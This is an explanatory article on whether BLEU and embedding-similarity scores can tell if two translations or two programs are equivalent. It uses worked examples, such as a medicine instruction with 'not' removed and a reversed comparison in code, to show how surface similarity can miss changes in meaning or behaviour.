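# BLEU and Embedding Similarity as Tests of Whether Two Model Outputs Are Equivalent

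## What it means for two outputs to be equivalent

People who evaluate language models often have to decide whether one output (the candidate) is equivalent to another text or program (the reference). A translation team compares a machine's sentence with a human translator's. A team that has asked a model to rewrite an old program wants to know whether the new program still does the same job. Careful comparison takes time, so evaluators commonly compute a similarity score instead. BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts how many of the candidate's short word sequences also occur in the reference. Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and measures the angle between the two vectors.

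BLEU and embedding similarity each produce a single number. An evaluator who wants to know whether two outputs look alike, mean the same or behave the same can easily take that number as the answer. Outputs that look alike have surface similarity, which is likeness in wording or code structure, regardless of meaning or behaviour. Meaning matters for text that someone reads, and behaviour matters for programs that a machine runs.

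Suppose the reference sentence is "the patient should not take the tablets with food". One candidate omits "not" and reads "the patient should take the tablets with food". All eight of its words occur in the reference in the same order, but it gives the opposite instruction. Another candidate, "these pills must not be taken with food", shares only three words with the reference but gives the same instruction.

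Two pieces of code can also look similar without being equivalent. Suppose a Python function takes two numbers and returns the larger with the line `return a if a > b else b`. Reversing the comparison sign makes it return the smaller. Programmers call a copy with one small deliberate change a mutant. The line `return max(a, b)`, which uses Python's built-in function, looks quite different from the original but also returns the larger number.

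| Candidate | In common with the reference | Equivalent to it? |
|---|---|---|
| "the patient should take the tablets with food" | all 8 words | No: opposite instruction |
| "these pills must not be taken with food" | 3 of 8 words | Yes |
| `return a if a < b else b` | 7 of 8 code symbols | No: returns the smaller number |
| `return max(a, b)` | 3 of 7 code symbols | Yes, if a and b are integers |

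Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, measured a slightly longer example, a function that checks whether a string is a palindrome by comparing letters from its two ends. Their surface similarity score averaged a comparison of the raw text and a comparison of the syntax trees. A version with one comparison operator swapped had a surface similarity of 0.99 to the original but zero agreement in behaviour. A rewrite that compares the string with its own reversal had a surface similarity of 0.48 and behaved identically.

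### Meaning preservation

Two texts preserve meaning when they convey the same content to a competent reader. Translation researchers have an older word for this, adequacy. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) describes adequacy as the extent to which a translation preserves the meaning of its source, and separates it from fluency, which is whether the output is grammatical and natural. A reader can judge fluency from the output alone, but judging adequacy requires a comparison, because a sentence can omit content or reverse a relation and still be fluent, as the sentence about tablets was after it lost its "not".

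We can't run two sentences and compare the results. A sentence has an effect only through a reader in a particular situation, so checking its meaning takes a reader's judgement, and what counts as the same content depends partly on what the text is for. Even the faithful paraphrase differs slightly from the original, because "must" is a little stronger than "should" and the paraphrase no longer mentions the patient. Someone deciding whether to take a pill at lunch will do the same thing after reading either version, but a lawyer comparing two drafts of a clinical guideline might well object to the changes.

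The reference can also be misleading. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where it is unclear whose proposal was rejected. A human translator may have chosen Mohan, perhaps because the target language required a choice. A candidate translation that makes the proposal Ravi's, or keeps the ambiguity, then differs from the reference without being a mistranslation. Gain and colleagues conclude that the source text should be the authority and the reference only supporting evidence. This seems right for translation, but it helps less when an evaluator is comparing two model answers that have no source text.

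Translation researchers use a set procedure to collect readers' judgements. For most language pairs in the 2025 evaluation at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, annotators marked each error in the text and then scored the translation on a slider from 0 to 100. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the guidelines described 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". In their example, an Italian sentence meaning "we don't speak Italian" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" and scores 25. The organisers collected two judgements of each translation under this protocol so that they could measure how closely annotators agreed.

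A translation can keep the content and still fail its purpose. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a Khmer translation scored 100 for meaning but only 50 for fit with its audience, and the annotator noted that the tone was "too harsh". In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) had a language model check translated dialogue against lists of yes-or-no criteria. All ten translation set-ups did best on content, worse on intent and tone, and worst on social fit. Meaning preservation in the narrow sense covers only content, which is a reasonable standard for a medicine label but perhaps too low for a condolence letter.

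### Functional equivalence

Two programs *f* and *g* are functionally equivalent on an agreed domain *D* if they behave identically on every input in *D*, that is, if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) define functional equivalence almost the same way in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, as identical outputs for all valid inputs. They list refactoring and translating code between languages among the tasks that depend on it.

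This definition suggests an execution-based test, which needs no reader. The test runs both programs on the same inputs and compares what they do. With a = 3 and b = 5, the reference and the `max` version return 5, but the mutant returns 3. That run shows the mutant is not equivalent to the reference, since a single counterexample is enough to disprove equivalence, as Allamanis and Yin (2025) point out in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*. Not every input reveals the difference, though. With a = 4 and b = 4, all three versions return 4.

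No number of test runs can prove in the same way that `max` is equivalent to the reference. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) notes that a test suite covers a finite part of a possibly infinite domain, so passing it shows agreement only on the inputs tested. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) instead checks for agreement on a finite set of tests. For one line of code, reasoning can establish equivalence where tests cannot. Two integers are either equal or one of them is larger, and in each case the reference and `max` return the same value.

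The restriction to integers matters because `max` and the reference line can return different results for other numbers. According to the Python issue tracker entry *Document 'stability' of builtin min() and max()*, `max` returns the first of several equal items. If a is the integer 1 and b is the decimal 1.0, `max(a, b)` therefore returns 1, while the reference line returns 1.0. Python treats them as equal, so whether this counts as a difference depends on how the evaluator compares outputs. NaN, the special value that marks an undefined numerical result, is a worse case. Every "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so if a is NaN and b is 1, the reference line returns 1 and `max` returns NaN.

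Evaluators therefore have to agree on the domain and on a rule for comparing outputs. Allamanis and Yin describe two versions of a prime-number check that differ only on negative or fractional inputs, which nobody was likely to supply. They also describe a task that asks for a list of positions without specifying an order, so [3, 4] and [4, 3] should count as the same answer. In a third example, two functions that count occurrences of a string disagree on certain Greek capitals. They suggest that this difference might not matter in a student exercise but might matter in software for several countries.

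A function's behaviour also includes effects other than its return value. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compare return values, exceptions, changes to objects, printed text and files written. They accept a pair of functions if everything matches on at least 80% of inputs. They chose this standard, which is looser than functional equivalence, so that a difference on a minor path, such as one version raising an error where the other returns zero, would not disqualify a pair.

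People still have to use judgement when comparing code, but only once, when they choose the domain and the comparison rule. A machine can then apply these to any number of pairs, whereas a reader has to judge every pair of sentences.

### Why evaluators use proxies

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed BLEU because developers of translation systems needed to see the effect of the changes they made daily, while human evaluations could take weeks or months and required labour that could not be reused. They offered the score as an "understudy" for human judges when people needed a quick or frequent evaluation. Such a score is a proxy, a measurement that is easier to obtain and is used in place of the property one cares about.

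With code, the obstacle is usually the tests, which Dristi and Dwyer point out take a lot of resources to write and run, and which some problems don't have. Functions from real projects also rarely run on their own, because they import packages, call outside services or read files. Meeus and colleagues had AI coding agents build a working environment around each function, and the average time ranged from two minutes for Python to five for Rust. Most of their samples contained 5,000 functions, which would take almost seven days of agent time at two minutes each. A similarity score needs only the two pieces of text, and Dristi and Dwyer counted 93 publications between 2021 and 2025 that used CodeBLEU, an adaptation of BLEU to code, as part of an evaluation.

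### Judging one output or a whole system

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on the level at which it is used. Segment-level use scores one segment, meaning a sentence or short passage, at a time. System-level use scores a whole translation system or model by its average score over many outputs.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for comparing whole systems and noted that its scores on individual sentences would often differ from human judgement. In their example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points because all the references happen to have "economy of East Asia", even though its phrase is perfectly good. They expected such errors to cancel out over a large body of text, since they affect every system alike. This argument is sound for comparing systems, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to decide about a single sentence on a leaflet.

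Later evidence mostly fits this picture. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, cites work from 2017 which found that metrics do better at the system level than on single sentences. Different methods can also do best at different levels. In the 2025 WMT results, Lavie and colleagues found that large language models were best at identifying the better system. At the segment level, older measures of similarity to a reference did best, including one that counts shared runs of characters. The organisers called that result surprising and could not fully explain it.

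Testing equivalence requires a yes-or-no decision about a particular pair of outputs, whereas comparing systems requires only a ranking. To make that decision from a score, someone has to choose a threshold and accept every pair that scores at or above it. Alongside its scoring and error-marking tasks, WMT (2026) added a yes-or-no task in which participants must state whether a translation is free of errors. The correct labels come from human annotation. A translation counts as error-free if it received a score of at least 85 and no annotator marked an error in it. The organisers warn participants not to apply the threshold of 85 to scores from other sources without checking.

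An output can rank high on an automatic metric and still fail many of the criteria it is judged by. Haznitrama and Oh took the outputs of one strong system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and examined the top quarter as ranked by each of four automatic metrics. Depending on the metric, 10.3% to 12.2% of these outputs met no more than 60% of the criteria on the conversation checklist. The checklist covers tone and social fit as well as content, so these are not all failures of meaning.

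### Correlation, error rates and AUC

Researchers most often report how good a proxy is as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of values rise and fall together. Suppose people rate three translations 20, 40 and 60. A metric that gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 with the ratings. If it gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the correlation falls to 0.5. Rank correlation uses only the order. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) has a real case with three systems translating into Hausa: BLEU put Claude first, people preferred GPT-4o, and this one swap gives a rank correlation of 0.5. (With three systems, that is a description of the swap and little more.)

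A metric that gave the same three translations 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 would also have a correlation of 1, so we can't use correlation to choose a threshold.

For verdicts, two rates are more useful. The true positive rate is the share of equivalent pairs that a rule accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of non-equivalent pairs that it accepts. For example, two equivalent pairs might score 0.9 and 0.6, and two non-equivalent pairs might score 0.7 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 accepts both equivalent pairs and one non-equivalent pair, so the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 rejects the non-equivalent pair that scored 0.7 but also the equivalent pair that scored 0.6, so the rates fall to 50% and 0%.

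AUC summarises all possible thresholds in one figure. It is the chance that a metric scores a randomly chosen equivalent pair above a randomly chosen non-equivalent one. The four pairs above allow four such match-ups. The equivalent pair has the higher score in three of them and loses only where 0.6 meets 0.7, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. (The initials stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, which statisticians call the ROC curve.)

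AUC averages over thresholds, so it can hide how a metric performs at the one threshold an evaluator uses. *Pterodactyl* (2026), a description of an entry to the WMT error-detection task, shows two example systems with comparable AUC whose yes-or-no decisions change very differently as the threshold moves. Meeus and colleagues found an AUC above 0.80 for every low-compute metric they compared with execution. But when they set the threshold to accept 1% of non-matching functions, the text-overlap metrics accepted only 26% to 29% of matching ones. The share of accepted pairs that are wrong also depends on the base rate, the share of pairs that were equivalent to begin with, which was about 2% in that dataset.

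## How BLEU scores a pair of texts

BLEU counts n-grams, which are short runs of *n* consecutive tokens. Tokens are the units that a program splits a text into, usually words and punctuation marks, or names, operators and brackets in code. For example, "with food" is a 2-gram and "tablets with food" is a 3-gram.

BLEU first calculates precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, for each *n* from 1 to 4. Papineni and colleagues saw that a plain count could give a poor candidate a high score. In their example, the candidate is the word "the" repeated seven times, and the reference contains "the" twice. All seven words occur in the reference, so the precision would be 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, which lowers the precision to 2/7.

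Precision takes no account of what a candidate leaves out. The fragment "the patient should not" consists entirely of n-grams from "the patient should not take the tablets with food", so all four of its precisions are 1. To offset this, Papineni and colleagues added a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length *c* and the reference's length *r*:

BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and BP = e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if *c* ≤ *r*

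The fragment has four words and the reference nine, so BP is e^(−1.25), or 0.29. The full score multiplies BP by the geometric mean of the four clipped precisions:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The result lies between 0 and 1, though many programs report it multiplied by 100.

### Four candidates scored

Here is the calculation for the two sentences about tablets and the two functions compared with `return a if a > b else b`. Each bracket and comma in the code counts as a separate token.

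| Candidate | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the patient should take the tablets with food" | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| "these pills must not be taken with food" | 3/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| `return a if a < b else b` | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| `return max(a, b)` | 3/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0.87 | 0 |

In the sentence that lost its "not", the only 2-gram missing from the reference is "should take". Two 3-grams and three 4-grams that span the gap also don't match. The geometric mean of the four precisions is 0.69, and the brevity penalty for one missing word lowers it to 0.61. The faithful paraphrase shares the words "not", "with" and "food" with the reference, including the pair "with food", but no run of three words. Its 3-gram precision is therefore zero, which alone makes the product of the four precisions zero.

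The code comes out the same way. Multiplying 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5 gives 1/16, whose fourth root is exactly 0.50, and the mutant is as long as the reference, so there is no penalty. The `max` version, which does the same job as the reference for integers, shares three single tokens with it and scores 0. (This is plain BLEU, without the changes that CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU make for code.)

In another paper of the same year, Papineni (2002) explained that single-word matches account for adequacy and longer matches for fluency. By that reading, the sentence without "not" has perfect adequacy, 8/8, and loses points only for fluency. A reader would instead judge the sentence fluent but inadequate.

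### Whole corpora and single sentences

BLEU can give a good paraphrase a score of 0 when it is used to score a single sentence against one reference. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) describe this use as very common in translation research, although BLEU was not designed for it. Zeros are rare in a large document because at least one 4-gram will almost certainly match somewhere.

BLEU scores a corpus (a collection of texts) by pooling the counts from its sentences, not by averaging their scores. The documentation of NLTK, a widely used Python library for processing language, explains that the program adds up the matches and the totals over all sentences before it divides. If the two tablet sentences made up a corpus, the pooled precisions would be 11/16, 7/14, 4/12 and 2/10, and BLEU would be 0.34, compared with 0.31 for the average of their separate scores. The difference is small here, but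 the paraphrase now adds to the score, because its matching words count towards the pooled matches and its missing 3-grams no longer reduce its contribution to zero.

BLEU pools its counts across the whole corpus, so the corpus score doesn't break down into scores for individual sentences. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues describe three real situations in which this lets a system's score improve in ways that are "questionable or even absurd". This can happen through the brevity penalty, which uses the total length of the corpus, so padding in one sentence can make up for words missing from another. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU to diagnose translation systems but not to evaluate individual texts.

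People do score individual texts with BLEU, though, and use smoothing to avoid the zeros. Smoothing replaces a zero count with a small positive number or adds to the counts. *ORANGE* (Lin and Och, 2004) adds 1 to both the matches and the total for every *n* above 1. The paraphrase's precisions are then 3/8, 2/8, 1/7 and 1/6.

Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared this with six other methods. One replaces each zero match count with a small constant, which they set to 0.1. Another, from the official scoring script of the US standards agency NIST, replaces the first zero with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on. Applied to the four candidates, these methods give quite different numbers:

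| Candidate | No smoothing | Zeros become 0.1 | Zeros become 1/2, 1/4, … | Add one for *n* > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" omitted | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 0 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Comparison reversed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| `max` version | 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The candidates rank in the same order in every column. Smoothing raises the scores of the paraphrase and the `max` version, but they remain far below those of the candidates that are not equivalent. Chen and Cherry found that every smoothing method brought sentence scores somewhat closer to human rankings than no smoothing did, and that the methods differed little. The choice may therefore not matter much for ranking outputs, but it matters a good deal when there is a fixed cut-off, since the same paraphrase can score anything from 0 to 0.19.

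### Tokenisation and the case for a standard

Smoothing is one of several BLEU settings that can vary. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, called BLEU "a constellation of parameterized methods" and listed among the parameters the number of references, the maximum n-gram length and how the length penalty is calculated. His main concern was preprocessing, which means changing the texts before counting n-grams, such as by splitting off punctuation, breaking up compound words or converting capitals to lower case.

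Small changes of this kind visibly affect the scores of short texts. If the sentence without "not" began with a capital T and the reference didn't, its BLEU would fall from 0.61 to 0.52. If a program split code only at spaces, `return max(a, b)` would have three tokens (`return`, `max(a,` and `b)`), and its score with add-one smoothing would fall from 0.18 to 0.09.

Post measured the effect on whole test sets. He repeatedly scored the output of one translation system from the 2017 WMT evaluation, changing only how he processed the output and the references. The same German–English translations scored 31.2 out of 100 with one common tokeniser and 33.0 with the official WMT script. That was the largest gap between ordinary configurations, and the average was around 1 point. Lowercasing everything raised the official score from 33.0 to 34.2. In a more extreme test, he replaced rare words with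 a placeholder in both the output and the references, as a careless research pipeline might, and the English–Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4 although the translations were no better.

Differences of this size are often larger than the gains that papers report for a new method, so a difference between two papers' scores may come from their tokenisers. Post examined seven well-cited papers and could not determine the exact configuration used in four of them. He admitted that an early version of his own workflow had processed the references in a way that changed scores by half a point.

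His remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads standard test sets and applies its own tokenisation, so that users don't handle the references themselves. It also prints a short string recording the settings, and two scores with the same string are comparable. The documentation for a more recent version shows a string that records one reference, case-sensitive matching, the WMT tokenisation and the smoothing that replaces zeros with 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

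Researchers have only partly adopted the remedy. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a survey of 769 papers, found that researchers often left out the SacreBLEU string that records the scoring settings, and that some compared SacreBLEU scores with scores computed differently. It also showed that normalising punctuation and tokenising aggressively before scoring could raise BLEU by several points.

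BLEU can also be computed directly on the word pieces that a language model's own tokeniser produces, which is convenient during training. Filipek (2025) does this in *TensorBLEU* and warns that the results are not comparable between models with different tokenisers.

### Several references

Because a good translation can use different words, Papineni and colleagues supplied several references. An n-gram earns credit if it occurs in any of them, up to the highest number of times it occurs in a single one. The brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the candidate.

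Suppose an evaluator adds a second reference by another translator, "these tablets must not be taken with food". The paraphrase differs from this reference only in using "pills" instead of "tablets". Its precisions rise to 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5, the lengths match, and BLEU goes from 0 to 0.71. Adding the reference fixes the problem here, and it takes little work if the extra translation already exists.

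The new reference also raises the score of the sentence without "not", from 0.61 to 0.69. The sentence's precisions don't change, but it has eight words, the same as the new reference, so the brevity penalty no longer applies. The paraphrase now scores 0.02 higher than this sentence. Adding references can raise the score of a good candidate that happens to match one of them, but it doesn't lower the score of a bad one.

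Using more references also makes scores harder to compare. Post scored the same English–Finnish output with one reference and with two and got 22.04 and 25.25. Code has a similar but worse problem, since there is no practical limit to the ways of writing a function and a set of references can't cover every correct one.

### Reorderings and substitutions

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) asked in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* how many different outputs would score at least as well as a given one. BLEU takes account of word order only through matching n-grams. Cutting the candidate between two neighbouring words that don't form a matching 2-gram loses no matches, so the pieces can go in any order. A candidate with *k* tokens and *b* matching 2-grams splits into *k* − *b* pieces, which can be arranged in (*k* − *b*)! ways.

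One example is a machine translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami. It has 18 tokens, and 10 of its 2-grams match a reference translation. Keeping those 2-grams intact leaves 8 pieces, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways without lowering the BLEU score. One arrangement begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". Some sentences from a system in a 2005 evaluation had more than 10^73 such arrangements.

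The sentence without "not" has 8 words and 6 matching 2-grams, so it splits into two pieces. Swapping them gives "take the tablets with food the patient should", which also scores 0.61. The reversed comparison has three pieces, which can be arranged in six ways. One arrangement, `b else b < return a if a`, isn't valid Python but still scores 0.50.

This argument is somewhat weaker now because today's language models seldom produce scrambled sentences such as "take the tablets with food the patient should". Callison-Burch and colleagues themselves noted that the number of arrangements shrinks as translations get closer to the reference.

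With code, though, the order of perfectly well-formed statements can matter, and a reordering can escape BLEU completely. Take this reference:

`x = x + 2; x = x * 3; x = x - 1`

A candidate that swaps the first two steps reads:

`x = x * 3; x = x + 2; x = x - 1`

Because `x = x` recurs before every operation, the two lines contain the same 1-grams through 4-grams, each the same number of times, so BLEU is 1. But if x starts at 1, it ends at 8 in the reference and 4 in the candidate. A perfect score therefore does not establish that two programs are identical, or even equivalent.

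Callison-Burch and colleagues also considered substitutions, which seem the more serious problem for fluent text. A word that matches nothing in the reference adds nothing to the score, so replacing it with another unmatched word leaves the score unchanged. In their example, "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken" without changing the score. Likewise, "he does not usually drink wine with food" has the same length as the faithful paraphrase and the same matches ("not", "with", "food" and "with food"), so the two sentences get the same BLEU score with every kind of smoothing in the table above.

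BLEU also has no list of synonyms. Replacing one word of the reference with a synonym, to get "the patient should not take the pills with food", gives a score of 0.66, barely above the 0.61 for the opposite instruction. All words also have equal weight. Dropping "take" instead of "not" scores 0.61 too, although most readers would still understand the clumsy result as a warning.

### Counting characters

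Some of the trouble with word forms goes away if one counts characters. chrF, which Popović proposed in 2015, compares runs of characters, normally from 1 to 6 characters long and ignoring spaces. "Taken" then gets partial credit for sharing "take" with the reference. chrF also measures recall, the share of the reference's character runs that occur in the candidate, so it needs no brevity penalty. In the usual version, with average precision *P* and average recall *R*, the score gives recall more weight:

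chrF = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

For the tablet sentences, chrF gives about 0.87 to the version without "not" and 0.31 to the paraphrase. The paraphrase now scores above zero without smoothing, but it still ranks below the version without "not" because chrF also measures surface similarity. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of words. In an example from the sacreBLEU documentation, the same set of German translations scores 20.8 with BLEU, 52.0 with chrF and 49.0 with chrF++, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which metric produced it.

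### What BLEU does well

Papineni described BLEU as "cheap, fast, and good", and the first two are hard to dispute. In Filipek's timings, NLTK took 0.76 seconds on a CPU to score 256 pairs of 1,024 tokens each, or about 3 milliseconds a pair. His own version took 0.019 seconds on a GPU for the whole batch. He wanted this speed so he could use BLEU as a reward during training, with a separate score for each output. This is riskier than using BLEU only for measurement, since a model trained this way on the tablet example would get a higher reward for dropping "not" than for paraphrasing.

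BLEU needs no training data or model, and it works in any language once someone has decided how to split the text into words. It also gives the same score every time for the same texts and settings, which makes it useful for detecting changes in a system. Callison-Burch and colleagues criticized BLEU but considered it appropriate for tracking broad changes to a single system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways.

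Anyone can also check a BLEU score by hand, as the calculations above show. If a score is surprising, an evaluator can list the n-grams that didn't match. For the sentence without "not", the only unmatched 2-gram is "should take", which shows exactly where the word is missing. The list is arguably more useful than the score, although it requires manual review.

BLEU is good at finding near-verbatim copies. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024), a study of generated code, notes that an exact match gets the highest possible score on every metric it compares, including BLEU. (Unsmoothed BLEU is an exception for texts of fewer than four tokens, which contain no 4-grams to match.) A long text that scores close to 1 almost certainly shares most of its wording with the reference, so BLEU is useful for finding copied passages or checking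 that an output has not changed. A high score is much weaker evidence that two texts mean the same thing, because a single word counts for less in a longer text. If a candidate differed from a 100-word leaflet only by omitting "not" from the instruction about tablets in the middle, BLEU would be about 0.97.

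## How embedding similarity scores a pair of texts

BLEU gave the faithful paraphrase of the tablet sentence a score of 0, partly because it treats "pills" and "tablets" as unrelated tokens. Embedding similarity can give credit for related words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and it is trained to give nearby vectors to texts that belong together, even when they use different words. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors.

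### From tokens to one vector

The model first splits a text into tokens (here words or parts of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. A neural network then updates these vectors layer by layer, mixing in information from the other tokens at each layer, to produce contextual vectors. For example, "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans, and "not" can change the vector of "take" in "do not take".

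A sentence of nine tokens now has nine vectors, but comparing whole texts requires one vector for each text. Pooling reduces the token vectors to one, usually by averaging them. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares nineteen models. Eleven average the token vectors, six use only the last token's vector, and two use the vector of a special marker that stands for the whole text. The pooled vector has the same number of dimensions whether the text is a sentence or a page.

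For two vectors *u* and *v* with *d* numbers each, the cosine is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*_d*v*_d) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

where |*u*| is the length of *u*. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. You (2025), in *Semantics at an Angle*, traces the measure to document search in the 1970s, where it kept long documents from seeming different from short ones merely because they contained more words. The cost is that cosine ignores the length of a vector, which You argues can carry information, such as how informative a word is.

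A toy calculation shows what averaging does to a small edit. Suppose a text has *n* different tokens, each with a vector of length 1, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. Someone replaces one token with a new one whose vector is perpendicular to all the others. The two texts still have *n* − 1 token vectors in common, and their averages have a cosine of

(*n* − 1) / *n*

If one token in a text of *n* tokens is replaced by a token whose vector has cosine *s* with the original's, the score is (*n* − 1 + *s*)/*n*. Replacing a word with an unrelated one (*s* = 0) therefore gives a score of 0.89 in a text of 9 tokens and 0.99 in a text of 100. Replacing it with a perfect synonym (*s* = 1) gives a score of 1, which is only 1/*n* higher, or 0.01 in a text of 100 tokens.

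Real embeddings are less simple, because changing one token also changes the contextual vectors of its neighbours. But small edits to long texts still tend to get very high scores, regardless of how they affect the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence announcing that funding "may be available" for Fulbright grants. With the embedding model SONAR, changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the sentences gives 0.98.

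Averaging also discards word order if the token vectors don't already reflect it. *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) notes that averaged word vectors are identical for every ordering of the same words, so "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse" would have a cosine of exactly 1. Contextual vectors avoid this because a token's vector depends on its position, but the measurements below show that the difference can be small.

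### Contrastive training

Developers of embedding models usually train them with a contrastive loss, which compares one matching text with many that don't match. You gives the most common form, called InfoNCE. For a text *u*, its match *v* and a set of candidates *v*₁ to *v*_N, the loss is

−log [ e^(cos(*u*, *v*)/τ) / (e^(cos(*u*, *v*₁)/τ) + … + e^(cos(*u*, *v*_N)/τ)) ]

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in cosine. The loss falls when *u* moves closer to its match or further from the other candidates. Training on millions of pairs gradually moves matching texts together and spreads the rest apart.

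What the cosine measures therefore depends on which texts count as a match. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the E5 models, intended for search, clustering and classification. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) lists the pairs used in the first stage of training a later version, including headlines with news articles, questions with answers, Reddit comments with replies, and scientific papers with papers they cite. The list also includes translations, which are the only pairs meant to be equivalent.

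Suppose a forum user asks whether some tablets can be taken with food. Training moves the question's embedding closer to the posted answer's, whether that answer is yes or no. Most of the other candidate answers will be about something else, so the model can pick out the match by topic alone. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to represent what a text is about, and much less to represent whether the text affirms or denies a claim.

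Training can include some incentive to separate a statement from its denial. The second training stage for the multilingual E5 models includes natural language inference data, in which people have marked whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. But this data is a small part of the training, and keeping a statement close to its denial is useful in a model built mainly for search, since someone searching for one would probably want to see the other.

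### Matching token to token

BERTScore, introduced in 2019, skips pooling and compares the contextual vectors of individual tokens. For each token in the candidate, it finds the reference token with the highest cosine, and the average of these values is its precision *P*. Doing the same for each token in the reference gives its recall *R*. The usual score combines them:

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

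We can apply this to the tablet sentences with the simplified vectors from the toy calculation. All eight words of the sentence without "not" have perfect matches in the reference, so *P* is 1. Eight of the reference's nine words have matches, so *R* is 8/9 and *F* is 0.94. For the faithful paraphrase, suppose that "pills" and "tablets", "must" and "should", and "taken" and "take" each have a cosine of 0.8. *P* is then 0.68, *R* is 0.60 and *F* is 0.64. Partial credit for related words raises the paraphrase's score a great deal, but the sentence without "not", which gives the opposite instruction, still scores higher.

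BERTScore also has settings that change its results. *BERTScore* (2019) recommends *F* for translation and a 24-layer model called RoBERTa-large for English text, but reports that no configuration is clearly better than all the others. (CodeBERTScore applies the same kind of matching to code.)

### Paraphrases with few words in common

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, made controlled changes to short descriptions of programming tasks from the website Stack Overflow. They kept 1,563 descriptions for which every change had succeeded. These are the average scores for four of the metrics they tested, including all-mpnet-base-v2, a small open embedding model, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large:

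| Compared with the original | BLEU | BERTScore | all-mpnet-base-v2 | text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms substituted | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Translated into French | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Antonyms substituted | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Unrelated description | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

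The French row shows that embedding similarity can match texts across languages. An English description and its French translation share few words beyond names and technical terms, so BLEU scores the pair at 0.13, barely above the 0.08 for two unrelated descriptions. With text-embedding-3-large, the translation scores 0.80 and the unrelated description 0.07. Smoothing BLEU would not close this gap, because recognizing a translation requires information about which words in the two languages mean the same thing.

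Embeddings also agree better with people's opinions of whole texts. *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025), a benchmark of embedding models and older similarity measures, tested how well each could predict which of two summaries people had preferred by picking the one more similar to the source text. Text-embedding-3-large was right 71% of the time, and the best of the older measures 61%. Parupudi compared cosine similarity with human similarity grades on STS-B, a standard set of graded sentence pairs. The rank correlation averaged 0.86 over ten models whose vectors are well spread out.

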